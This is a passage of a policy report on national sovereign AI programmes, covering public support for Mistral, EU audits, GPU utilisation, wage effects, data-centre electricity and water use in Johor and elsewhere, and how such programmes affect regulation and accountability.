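The last column is a judgement, because we cannot observe how the company would have developed under other conditions. But the timing rules out some explanations. The strategy's main grant scheme for generative AI committed its first money in June 2024, when Mistral had already released several models. By mid-2025 the state had paid out only €50 million for generative AI and computing, almost €40 million of it to enlarge one public supercomputer. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch company ASML. Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investment institution, lists Bpifrance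 among the existing investors that joined the round, alongside American funds and Nvidia.

Public support probably mattered more for where Mistral started than for how large it became. France had trained the founders, and foreign laboratories in Paris had given them experience with large models. Meta opened its laboratory there in 2015, three years before the strategy. The founders might have moved to London or California, so government attention and a state investor could have helped keep them in France. It is hard to tell how much, because the same conditions also attracted private investors.

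An international group of researchers trained the publicly supported BLOOM model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and released it in July 2022. The Cour des comptes considers it a scientific success that performed about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The auditors blame insufficient funding and a lack of strong management and participating companies.

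Mistral's fundraising also makes national investment statistics harder to interpret. French start-ups of all kinds have raised more than €8 billion so far in 2026, compared with €7.8 billion in all of 2025, according to The French Tech Journal (2026). Mistral's €3 billion makes up more than a third of the 2026 total. A large increase in a country's start-up investment can therefore reflect the success of one company, whose main investors may be foreign.

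### The European audit of 2024

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, was more critical in its May 2024 review of the European Commission's AI plans. It found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. The gap between AI investment in the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

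The auditors also found that the Commission had no proper system for tracking results, so nobody could say what all the investment had achieved. The Commission's investment targets had not changed since 2018, and it had not settled how much each member state would contribute to them. EU-funded infrastructure, including testing facilities and shared data platforms, had been slow to start, and the EU had provided only modest amounts of capital to young companies.

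In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, and followed it with plans for computing power, skills, science and AI adoption. The Cour des comptes thinks the European audit contributed to this change of direction. The planned AI gigafactories are still at the tender stage.

Measurement of results may improve more slowly. In November 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that AI research projects need measurable targets, but it did not want these to add to the work of the governments and organisations that run the projects. Less reporting leaves more time for research but makes the next audit harder. The EU's target for the use of AI by firms is easy to check. It wants 75% of firms to use AI by 2030, and 20% did in 2025, according to Eurostat, its statistics office.

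### Are subsidised GPUs in use?

A public data centre can fail simply by standing idle, and the usual measure of this is utilisation:

utilisation = GPU-hours used ÷ GPU-hours available

France's Jean Zay supercomputer opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops (16 million billion calculations per second) and now has 126. According to the Cour des comptes, demand exceeded supply after every extension, and researchers now ask for more than five times the computing time available. The latest extension cost about €45 million. A team of engineers helps people use the machine.

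However, computing time on Jean Zay is free for researchers who publish their results, and people ask for more of something when it is free. Five times the demand therefore does not mean that France should build a machine five times as large. Some users would have rented GPUs from a cloud company if Jean Zay had been full, so for them the subsidy saved money without changing the research. It made more difference to the research of a doctoral student with no computing budget, whose project would probably not have happened otherwise.

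India's public figures are less informative, because the count of more than 38,000 GPUs in its pool includes idle ones and so doesn't measure use. Low use would cost the government little, since it subsidises only the GPU time that customers rent. A government that buys its own machines, as South Korea plans to do, pays for them even when they are idle.

Software can also be available but little used. Albert API, which gives French public bodies access to open-weight models, handles about 10,000 requests a day from more than 200 digital products, or fewer than 50 per product on average. The Cour des comptes found too little objective evidence to judge the service's effect.

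### Jobs, wages and productivity

#### Permanent jobs in data centres

Data centres employ far more people during construction than in operation. In 2024 the legislative audit commission in Virginia, the American state with the most data centres, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building (about 23,000 square metres) has around 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Up to about 1,500 people may work on the site at the busiest point of construction.

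The ratio could be somewhat different in a middle power, but computers need little day-to-day attention anywhere. A government that spent €100 million attracting such a building would pay €2 million per permanent job, and more if some of the workers would have found other jobs nearby. Public money for data centres therefore needs another justification, such as better research or protection against a cut-off. The companies that use the computing power may employ more people, but they don't have to be near the building.

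#### Productivity in public services

Three French government inspectorates (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) report that officials who answer comments on the public feedback site Services publics + cut their average reply time from 19 days to 3 after they began using AI to search documents. Users are also more satisfied. The legal department of the economic and finance ministries has halved the time it spends looking for documents.

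These are large improvements, and AI is a plausible cause because finding the right text takes up much of the work. But the before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from other changes, such as extra staff or fewer messages, that may have contributed. Comparing offices that got the tool early with similar offices that got it later would remove most of this uncertainty. The inspectorates' figure that state buyers will save more than 60% of the time they spend finding suppliers is a forecast.

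Faster replies are also evidence for adopting AI, whoever built the model. They can be attributed to having a French model only if officials could not have used a foreign one, for example because the messages were confidential.

#### Wages

One of the best studies of AI's effect on wages comes from Denmark. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. The economists compared changes in earnings between workers who used chatbots and those who did not, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not.

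Workers said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average. But the economists found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. Chatbot use can therefore spread quickly without measurably affecting wages for at least two years. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so later effects may be larger.

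Michallet and Garnier report that companies which use AI strategically gain 20% to 40% in productivity on their main processes. These companies may well be better managed than others, and a gain on one process is smaller when spread across the whole firm. If even widespread use of chatbots barely changed Danish wages at first, a national programme that reaches a few hundred companies will not visibly change the average wage.

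### Do countries with larger programmes adopt more AI?

France and Germany have announced the largest public AI investments in the EU, according to the European Court of Auditors. Eurostat found that about 10% of French firms and about 20% of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, compared with an EU average of 13.5%. Adoption was higher in Denmark, at about 28%, though its government had spent far less on AI.

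This does not show that the French programme failed. Danish firms were already more digital, and a company that keeps its records on paper cannot do much with AI. Countries also differ in the size of their firms and in their mix of industries. A government may start a large programme because its firms are behind, so high spending could coincide with low adoption even if the spending helped. And most of the French money went to research, which affects ordinary firms slowly, if at all.

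It is better to compare how fast adoption grows, because many national differences stay roughly the same from year to year. The EU average rose by almost half in one year, to 20% in 2025. French adoption grew while adoption was growing nearly everywhere, so most of its rise cannot be due to anything only France did, though a particular French scheme could have added a little.

The ranking also depends on whether one counts people or firms. The Cour des comptes cites a Microsoft report from November 2025 that puts France among the five countries with the most widespread AI use. Microsoft estimated the share of people who use AI, whereas Eurostat asks firms whether they use it. An employee who uses ChatGPT without telling the employer counts in Microsoft's figure but may be missing from Eurostat's. The other countries in Microsoft's top five were the UAE and Singapore, which have large sovereign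 AI programmes, and Norway and Ireland, whose programmes are much smaller.

French officials have a similar problem at home. Their starting figures for AI use include 7% of firms with more than ten employees for AI adapted to the firm's needs, 15% for ready-made tools, and 13% of small and medium-sized companies for AI of any kind. The government wants the last figure to reach 80% by 2030. If it changes the definition before then, it could appear to meet much of that target without any change in how firms work.

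### Cancelled and stalled projects

Governments announce successes more readily than cancellations, so lists of AI projects tend to make programmes look better than they are. The Cour des comptes identified several French projects that ended early or never started. In October 2021 the prime minister announced a €77 million research programme on digital education, which the state cancelled after more than two years of preparation. A national platform for digital skills never received funding, and €40 million for permanent research posts was postponed from the second phase to the third.

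Some projects stopped because the technology did not work well enough. In 2023 the state's digital agency tested Albert France Services, a chatbot for staff who help the public with paperwork. Its answers were not good enough, and staff could not reliably trace them to a source. Ending a small trial for that reason is sensible, but cancelling a programme after two years of preparation is more wasteful because the researchers could have spent that time on other work.

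A change of government can also interrupt a project. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The university had already spent about £30 million on a building for the supercomputer. Private partners can withdraw too, as OpenAI did when it shelved Stargate UK.

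The harm from such delays depends on what people do in the meantime. A company can usually rent GPUs elsewhere. University researchers with a fixed budget may have to give up an experiment, and a start-up that planned around a public machine may run out of money.

### How to find out what a programme caused

Competitions for subsidies offer one of the best ways to measure additionality. Officials often rank applicants and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so if those just above it do much better afterwards, the subsidy is the most likely reason.

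The economist Sabrina Howell used this method in 2017 to study the US Department of Energy's grants to small technology companies. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Larger grants at a later stage had little effect. Her study, though not about AI, shows that public money can cause private investment, and that the effect depends heavily on when a company gets the money.

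France could evaluate Jean Zay in the same way. Demand is more than five times supply, so its managers have to turn down or reduce many requests. If they kept the scores, a researcher could follow projects above and below the cutoff for a few years and compare their publications, start-ups and later jobs. This would also show how many rejected applicants found computing power elsewhere.

India and Japan both select the companies and researchers they subsidise, so they could do the same with little extra effort. South Korea's model competition is harder to evaluate. Only four teams took part in its second round, and a difference between the three that advanced and Motif, which was eliminated, could easily be due to chance. A study of the competition's wider effects would need a larger group, such as the engineers who worked on the models or the Korean firms that use them.

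These three programmes are also very new, so they have had little time to affect wages, researchers' careers or the survival of companies. Officials publicise figures on what the money bought, such as the number of GPUs or a model's benchmark score. To measure the programmes' effects later, governments need to keep records now on the applicants they reject, so that researchers can compare them with the applicants who were funded.

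## Electricity, water and local opposition

A data centre takes electricity, and often water, from the same networks as the homes, farms and factories around it. How much it takes depends on its size and cooling system, so a sovereign data centre strains local supplies about as much as a commercial one of the same design.

### From chips to emissions

In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) base their estimates on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs contains 128 such servers and needs about 1.31 megawatts (MW) for computing.

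Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the amount its computers use. The world average is 1.41, but a company's data centre in a hot climate may have a PUE of 1.8. At that level, a cluster running at full power all year uses:

1.31 MW × 1.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 20,600 megawatt-hours (MWh)

Emissions depend on how the local grid generates its power. Bangladesh burns fossil fuels for almost all its electricity and emits about 0.696 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Sweden relies mainly on hydropower and nuclear plants and emits about 0.02 tonnes:

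Bangladesh: 20,600 × 0.696 ≈ 14,300 tonnes a year

Sweden: 20,600 × 0.02 ≈ 410 tonnes a year

Reducing the PUE to 1.2 would cut the Bangladeshi figure by a third, while moving the work to Sweden would cut it by 97%. However, the Swedish figure is probably too low because Sweden exports electricity. If the data centre uses power that would otherwise have been exported, a neighbouring country may burn more gas or coal to replace it.

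Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, using roughly 1.8 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water, and immersion cooling submerges the servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Both need much less water, though closed-loop systems can use more electricity in hot weather.

### Estimates for the Global South

Syed and colleagues applied this method to the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. They combined Nvidia's specifications with public data on power grids and water stress, and assumed evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.8. The results are for hypothetical clusters of 1,024 GPUs:

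| Country | Cooling water per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 million litres | 14,330 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |

Water matters most in the UAE, which scores 4.82 out of 5 for water stress and gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination. Desalination uses a lot of energy, so cooling with desalinated water adds to emissions. Immersion cooling would reduce the cluster's water use by 98%, to about 0.57 million litres. In Bangladesh, flooding may be a bigger problem than scarcity, because more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year. Bangladesh's draft national AI policy calls for central purchasing of GPUs but does not specify where to put them.

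The UAE cluster would use 94,000 litres of water a day, enough for 940 people who each need 100 litres. That is a small amount for a country. UAE residents use more than 500 litres a day each, so the cluster would use less water than 190 of them.

Syed and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. They did not measure any working site, and the differences in water use come from assumed rates of about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour in Kenya and 3 in the UAE. They consider their power figures conservative, but 10.2 kilowatts is a whole server's maximum, and few clusters run at their maximum all year. On the other hand, the estimates leave out emissions from making the chips and water used by power stations.

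The study also compares training a national model on 4,096 GPUs, which takes about 3,760 MWh excluding cooling, with adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for a week, which takes 1.7 MWh. The difference is a good environmental argument for adaptation, but the two methods do not produce equivalent models, and serving millions of users could take more energy than either.

Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, environmental protection and citizens' affordable access to resources at the same time. They base this on four cases, which are too few to establish such a rule, and none is a rich country with clean power and plenty of water.

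### Johor: what is planned and what is running

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has one of Asia's fastest-growing data centre industries. When Singapore halted new data centres from 2019 to 2022, much of the demand moved to Johor. Most of Johor's sites are commercial and many are foreign-owned, so they are not a sovereign AI programme, but they show the effects of building this quickly.

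Johor had 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021 and now has 1,110 MW in operation (Mustaffa, *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*, 2026). Planned capacity, including projects under construction, is 7,000 MW (AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026). The state investment agency counts 65 projects at various stages of approval. Malaysia as a whole has approved 117 data centres worth RM385.7 billion (about $95 billion), though some may never open (The Star, *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other*, 2026).

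Data centres have used about 7% of Malaysia's electricity this year. Their share reached a record 9.3% during hot weather in August, when cooling systems had to work harder, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Forecasts vary widely:

| Forecaster | Area | Data centres' share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| BMI, a research firm | Johor's data centres, as a share of Peninsular Malaysia's supply | 18% by 2031 |
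| Energy Commission | Peninsular Malaysia | Up to 31% by 2035 |
| Energy ministry | Malaysia | 21% by 2050 |

The ministry expects national electricity demand to rise from 22.5 gigawatts (GW) in 2027 to 49.8 GW in 2050, and data centres' share of it to rise from 11% to 21%. These figures imply that data centres would add about 8 GW, less than a third of the total increase. The headline of The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) nevertheless attributes the increase to data centres.

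In the shorter term, data centres matter much more. BMI expects new data centres in Johor to need about 30 million MWh a year by 2031, equal to more than 90% of the net growth in Peninsular Malaysia's electricity generation, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average load of 3.4 GW, so BMI evidently does not expect all 7 GW of planned capacity to be running at full power by then.

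Connecting the sites may be harder than generating the power. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but major grid projects in Malaysia typically take five to ten. The head of Johor's investment agency told Mustaffa that utilities had to bring forward upgrades they had planned for 2030 or 2035.

### Who pays for the power

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Power lines and substations cost about the same however much electricity flows through them, so a data centre that pays its share for decades can reduce what everyone else pays. But if it closes early, households and factories may have to pay for equipment they do not need. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports a warning that some operators' short commitments could make it hard to recover the cost of grid investments.

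Bills can also rise because demand grows faster than supply. PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, uses auctions to pay power stations to be available when needed, and customers ultimately pay for this. The independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of a 2024 auction to existing and expected data centres.

Malaysia is trying to prevent this. It announced a separate wholesale electricity market for large users in November, and BMI says new data centres must show they have their own power and water supplies before they can connect to the grid. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the government would study higher electricity and water tariffs for data centres and other very profitable companies but had no plans to raise household electricity tariffs, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026). It is too early to tell whether these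 measures will protect households.

The benefits also depend on local rules. Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres provided up to 31% of local government revenue in five areas where the industry is established. But Ng Sze Han, who is responsible for investment in the Malaysian state of Selangor, told Reuters that data centres had brought limited benefits to the local economy. Selangor now requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Construction also creates jobs, but few are permanent.

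### Water in Johor

The operators of Johor's 19 operational data centres requested 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million. This is 1.05% of the state's treated water output, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). The figure is the amount approved rather than metered use, although EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) describes it as water use.

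Some people blamed data centres for falling water levels in six dams, but state officials attributed the fall to drought and El Niño and pointed out that the data centres get their water from treatment plants on the Johor River. This is a good answer to the complaint about the dams, but it does not show that the river can support much more growth. Supplying all 7,000 MW of planned capacity at the current rate per megawatt would take about 134 million litres of water a day, or 6.6% of the state's present output.

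New cooling systems could keep the figure lower. Johor has banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day. The Chinese operator ZData says its site uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans closed-loop cooling. But other states may be less careful. In October a federal minister told parliament that states sometimes approve data centres without considering how much water is available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

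### What residents and authorities did

Malaysia's first data centre protest was mainly about construction work. ZData and NTT bought 43.5 hectares beside the Taman Nusa Bayu housing estate in 2024, and early the next year developers began clearing the land, including a hill that residents valued. Residents complained of dust, flash floods and cracks in their houses. About 50 of them protested on 7 February 2026 and asked the state government for more information about its plans and how those plans would affect power and water.

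The master developer, Tropicana Firstwide, agreed to put up more hoardings and cover bare soil with netting, according to w.media's *Johor data center to tackle dust pollution following protest* (2026). It remained unclear who was responsible for the dust. ZData said it was probably coming from a neighbouring plot, and Tropicana said it did not own the plots next to ZData's site.

In March the local assemblyman, Pandak Ahmad, admitted that the state should have consulted residents first. *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that he said future data centres should be farther from homes. The approvals had already gone through, so he could only try to limit the damage. Residents near other sites also complained that nobody had consulted them, according to Asia News Network's *Residents in Malaysia’s Johor choke on dust, noise*.

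By November, people in a more expensive neighbourhood were worried about house prices. One owner listed her home after workers started on a 64 MW data centre and erected pylons nearby, and only two potential buyers had enquired in six months. But Johor also had more than 4,200 completed homes unsold, so the pylons may not be the main reason for the lack of interest.

In Brazil, the dispute is partly about Indigenous rights. The energy company Casa dos Ventos is developing a large data centre for TikTok in Caucaia, a drought-prone municipality in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The state environment agency licensed it after a simplified assessment. Members of the Anacé people, who live nearby, said nobody had properly consulted them, and occupied the agency's headquarters in 2025. Federal prosecutors investigated the licensing. The developer replied that closed-loop cooling would use little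 water and that wind farms would supply the power.

Brazil's federal government supports building data centres at home partly to reduce the country's reliance on those abroad. In September 2025 it offered tax breaks to operators that use clean power and reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the domestic market. A data centre could therefore qualify while using most of its electricity to serve foreign customers, which makes it hard to justify to nearby residents on grounds of national independence.

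### Does sovereignty make the conflict worse?

The World Bank thinks it does, because a government, unlike a company, cannot move a blocked project abroad. Johor is one of its examples, but the developers there were private companies, and they stayed. ZData and NTT had already bought their land. Companies can more easily choose another country for their next site, and the property firm Savills reports growing interest in Thailand.

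Governments can also move a project to another region, pick a former industrial site or use less water. Some can host their computing abroad. Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives Estonia legal control of the facility. A country with scarce or dirty power could run some of its AI in a similar way, though it would depend on the host's electricity and goodwill in a crisis.

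A data centre's size probably matters more for local opposition than whether it belongs to a sovereign AI programme. If the 10,000 GPUs that South Korea plans to buy used as much power as H100s, they would draw about 13 MW before cooling, a fifth of the capacity of the Johor data centre that worried homeowners. On the same assumption, an EU gigafactory with 100,000 chips would draw about 130 MW, and newer chips would draw more. Small national facilities can avoid most local conflicts, but a gigafactory could cause the same conflicts as a commercial site.

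The World Bank's argument is stronger where a government both promotes a project and decides whether to approve it. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. In 2025, ministers overruled a local council's refusal and approved a 90 MW commercial site at Iver, near London. Campaigners challenged the approval in court, and in January 2026 the government conceded an error over the environmental assessment. Treating data centres as a national priority can speed up decisions, but it also gives officials a reason to overlook objections they should consider.

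### Cheap, clean power as an advantage

For some countries, electricity is the best reason to build data centres at home. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other part of sovereign AI. Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates, which reduce the energy needed for cooling. Canada's energy regulator also cites the country's clean and fairly cheap power.

Finland's LUMI supercomputer is in a former paper mill in Kajaani, which already had a strong grid connection, so it needed little new land. It runs on hydropower. Residents benefit from its waste heat, which can supply about a fifth of the town's district heating.

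Cheap power reduces the cost of computing only modestly because chips cost more than the electricity to run them. If the 1,024-GPU cluster costs $35 million and lasts five years, it costs $7 million a year. The 20,600 MWh it uses annually would cost about $3.1 million at $150 per MWh and $1 million at $50, so the cheaper electricity would cut the combined cost by about a fifth. This saving could decide where a company builds, but it would not make up for being unable to buy the chips.

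The advantage also lasts only while there is spare power. Since 2023, new connections of 5 MW or more in Quebec have needed government approval, because companies were asking for more electricity than the province could supply. British Columbia has limited the power available to new AI projects to 300 MW over two years and makes them compete for it. Such limits protect other customers and let a government demand more in return for its electricity, such as computing time for local researchers or heat for nearby homes.

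## Effects on regulation, public accountability and international safety work

A government that pays for AI also has to regulate it, buy it sensibly and protect people from its misuse. A national programme can bring in the engineers and knowledge needed for this work. It can also give ministers a reason to treat companies they have funded leniently.

### Do these programmes make states more capable?

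The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made European states stronger, because rulers who wanted to win had to tax, centralise and build administrations. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, asks whether competition over AI now has a similar effect. He compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using leaders' statements since 2017, national strategies and the institutions each country created. He rates four kinds of state capacity:

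| Capacity | Meaning | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Directing or restricting industry | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Raising money, data and other resources | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Providing research networks, training and infrastructure | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
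| Informational | Gathering and analysing evidence for decisions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Wang concludes that states build more capacity when their leaders perceive a sharper rivalry. The United States treats China as a strategic competitor, and Singapore's leaders describe AI as a matter of national survival. Brazil has no serious regional rival and did not officially link AI to national sovereignty until 2024.

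The study cannot show that the AI race caused these changes, because Wang deliberately chose four countries whose capacity had grown. Testing this would also require countries that felt the same pressure but did not respond. Some ratings also rely on announcements. The American rating for raising resources counts the $500 billion Stargate project as government-backed, although companies and investors fund it. France's informational rating relies heavily on INESIA, an AI evaluation institute founded in 2025 that coordinates existing public bodies and has no legal status of its own. French auditors who examined how the national strategy worked in practice found its coordination weak.

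Three of the four capacities are mainly about promoting AI. The fourth, informational capacity, is the closest to what a regulator needs, and Brazil gets the same rating for it as the United States with a far smaller budget. Brazil's 2024 plan created an AI observatory and a national centre for algorithmic transparency. Wang notes that informational capacity takes fewer resources than the others. If so, a country can learn to govern AI without first paying for a large model or data centre.

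#### Can a government change its mind?

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, applies a stricter test of state capacity by asking whether institutions can notice that an AI system is going wrong and do something about it. Tran reviews 72 sources on sovereignty, innovation and public administration and derives five conditions. Institutions must recognise and retain knowledge, pass it on, protect people who raise objections, have someone with the authority to correct the problem, and keep a workable alternative.

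The last two conditions are separate because a hospital could meet one without the other. A committee might have the power to order a hospital to stop using an AI system, but have no safe replacement for it. Another hospital might be able to switch systems easily, but have nobody who is required to listen to complaints. Neither hospital could correct a mistake, even if it owned the system.

Tran compares the United States, China and France, and finds far more evidence about money, researchers and formal rules than about whether anyone used them to correct a decision. In an OECD index of AI capacity, for example, France scores 0.71 for its policy environment, against a median of 0.44 for 38 countries, but exactly the median for jobs and skills. These two scores don't measure whether a French hospital could replace a bad AI system.

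Tran chose the sources by judgement and did not keep a full record of the search, so nobody can check what the review left out. No one has tested the five proposed conditions, and the sources on China are mostly in English.

France's health data platform comes close to the complete sequence Tran was looking for, since objections to Microsoft's cloud eventually led the government to choose a French host. But the correction took from 2019 to 2026 and is still unfinished. It also concerned a foreign supplier, and it would be harder to show that officials can drop a national system their own ministers have promoted.

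#### Does regulation require ownership?

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy institute at Cambridge, argues that without control over data and infrastructure, Britain may lack the power to audit algorithms or set its own standards. It wants a rising share of public AI contracts to go to domestic firms. The claim about audits is plausible for systems the state uses, since a buyer that runs the system can inspect its records.

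The argument that a national model strengthens regulation is less convincing for the wider market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. Italy's influence came from European law and from a market that OpenAI did not want to lose, not from owning any part of the system. A small country without such law or such a market would have less influence over OpenAI, and a national model would not add much to it.

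### Do governments go easier on companies they fund?

A ministry that has invested in an AI company may be reluctant to support strict rules, because they can reduce the value of its investment and embarrass the minister who approved it. France's state investment bank owns shares in Mistral, and South Korea plans to buy shares in the developer of its frontier model.

The negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, were an early case of national champions influencing governments' positions. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other applications are built, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied against such rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final law kept binding duties but exempted many open models from some of them.

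#### The Digital Omnibus

Companies and governments made the same arguments again two years later. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. On 18 November, at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay. The next day the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

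The Commission's main reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would therefore have faced legal duties without knowing how to meet them. The Commission also argued that simpler rules would help European firms innovate and grow, and estimated that the wider package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society groups objected that the package would weaken people's rights.

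The EU's AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery by a year, to August 2028. But they also tightened the law by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

During the delay, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not on the AI Act's requirements for testing, records and human oversight. This fits a 2024 study by the political scientist Daniel Mügge, cited by Tran, which found that the EU's debate on AI sovereignty focuses more on independence and competitiveness than on citizens' own control.

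The delay is much weaker evidence that public funding for AI companies softens regulation. The standards would have been late even if Europe had no AI industry, and American companies and the US government also wanted lighter rules. The delay also did little to help Mistral's core business, because the duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

#### South Korea's threshold

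South Korea funds AI developers more directly than the EU does. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies special safety duties only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10²⁵ operations. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines under the Act for at least a year.

SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well under both limits. The planned frontier programme is a closer case. If each of its 10,000 GPUs performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 90 days:

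10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is eight times the EU's threshold but slightly under South Korea's, which a longer run would exceed. There is no sign that officials chose South Korea's threshold to protect Korean companies, since California uses the same one in its law on frontier models. But the ministry that funds the developers also supervises them, so it would be safer for another body to decide when to change the threshold.

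### Contracts that outsiders cannot check

Governments have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a contract secret, such as a supplier's prices or the layout of a secure data centre, but they may hide much more. In November 2023 England's National Health Service awarded a contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by Palantir for a platform that connects hospitals' data. The campaign group Good Law Project found that 417 of the published contract's 586 pages were completely blacked out. This was ordinary procurement rather than part of a sovereign AI programme, but such programmes often buy from similar companies.

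Treating AI as a strategic asset may make secrecy easier to justify. The EU's founding treaties allow a member state to withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Brookings recommends that governments use security exceptions to favour partners' companies in joint purchasing, and officials could make a similar argument for not publishing the terms of those purchases.

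Some arrangements fall outside procurement rules. Britain's memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are public, but they are not contracts, so competitors had no chance to bid. If a company's staff then help a ministry design a service, the company may be better placed to win the contract that follows.

National champions can be just as hard to examine, as South Korea's undisclosed support for SK Telecom's model shows. But South Korea's competition also gave rival companies a reason to complain, and Motif's objection led the science ministry to publish detailed scores. When a government picks one company without a competition, there is no losing bidder to demand such details, so scrutiny depends more on auditors and parliament.

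Tran recommends building safeguards into the contract from the start. The buyer would test the system in stages, have access to its logs, give affected people a way to appeal, and agree in advance on how to exit the contract. Programmes would also have to report failures and dependencies alongside spending, and would be renewed only after an independent review.

### Protecting citizens or watching them

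Developers who control how a model is trained can protect people's rights. The Swiss team that built Apertus excluded from its training data websites whose owners had opted out of AI data collection, even when an archive had copied the pages before the owners objected. Because that data is public, outsiders can check what the model was trained on.

A government can also use the same control against its citizens. In December 2019, before the current programmes, *The New York Times* reported that, according to American officials, the UAE's government used the messaging app ToTok to follow users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press traced the app's ownership to G42, the technology group that is now building the UAE's AI campus. A co-founder of ToTok denied that it was a spying tool, but Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. ToTok appealed to users partly because the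 UAE blocked calls on foreign apps such as WhatsApp.

Governments can also try to influence what a model tells people. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot gave a critical answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Days later, the IT ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indians. It dropped the permission requirement within two weeks, after the industry protested.

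That dispute was public because Google was an independent company. A ministry that funds a model and supplies its data could ask for changes privately. There is no good evidence that India has done this with the models it supports. Such changes would be easier to detect in open-weight models, which researchers can test themselves.

The danger is greatest when a government promotes a national model and also blocks the alternatives. A biased public chatbot does limited harm if people can compare its answers with those of ChatGPT or Gemini, but it would do far more if it were the only chatbot available, much as ToTok was almost the only app available for free calls. Subsidies for domestic AI therefore threaten free expression less than bans on foreign AI do.

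### More developers, more risk?

Some researchers fear that every new AI developer makes a serious accident or misuse more likely. One reason is that competition tempts developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when speed depends more on skipping precautions than on skill.

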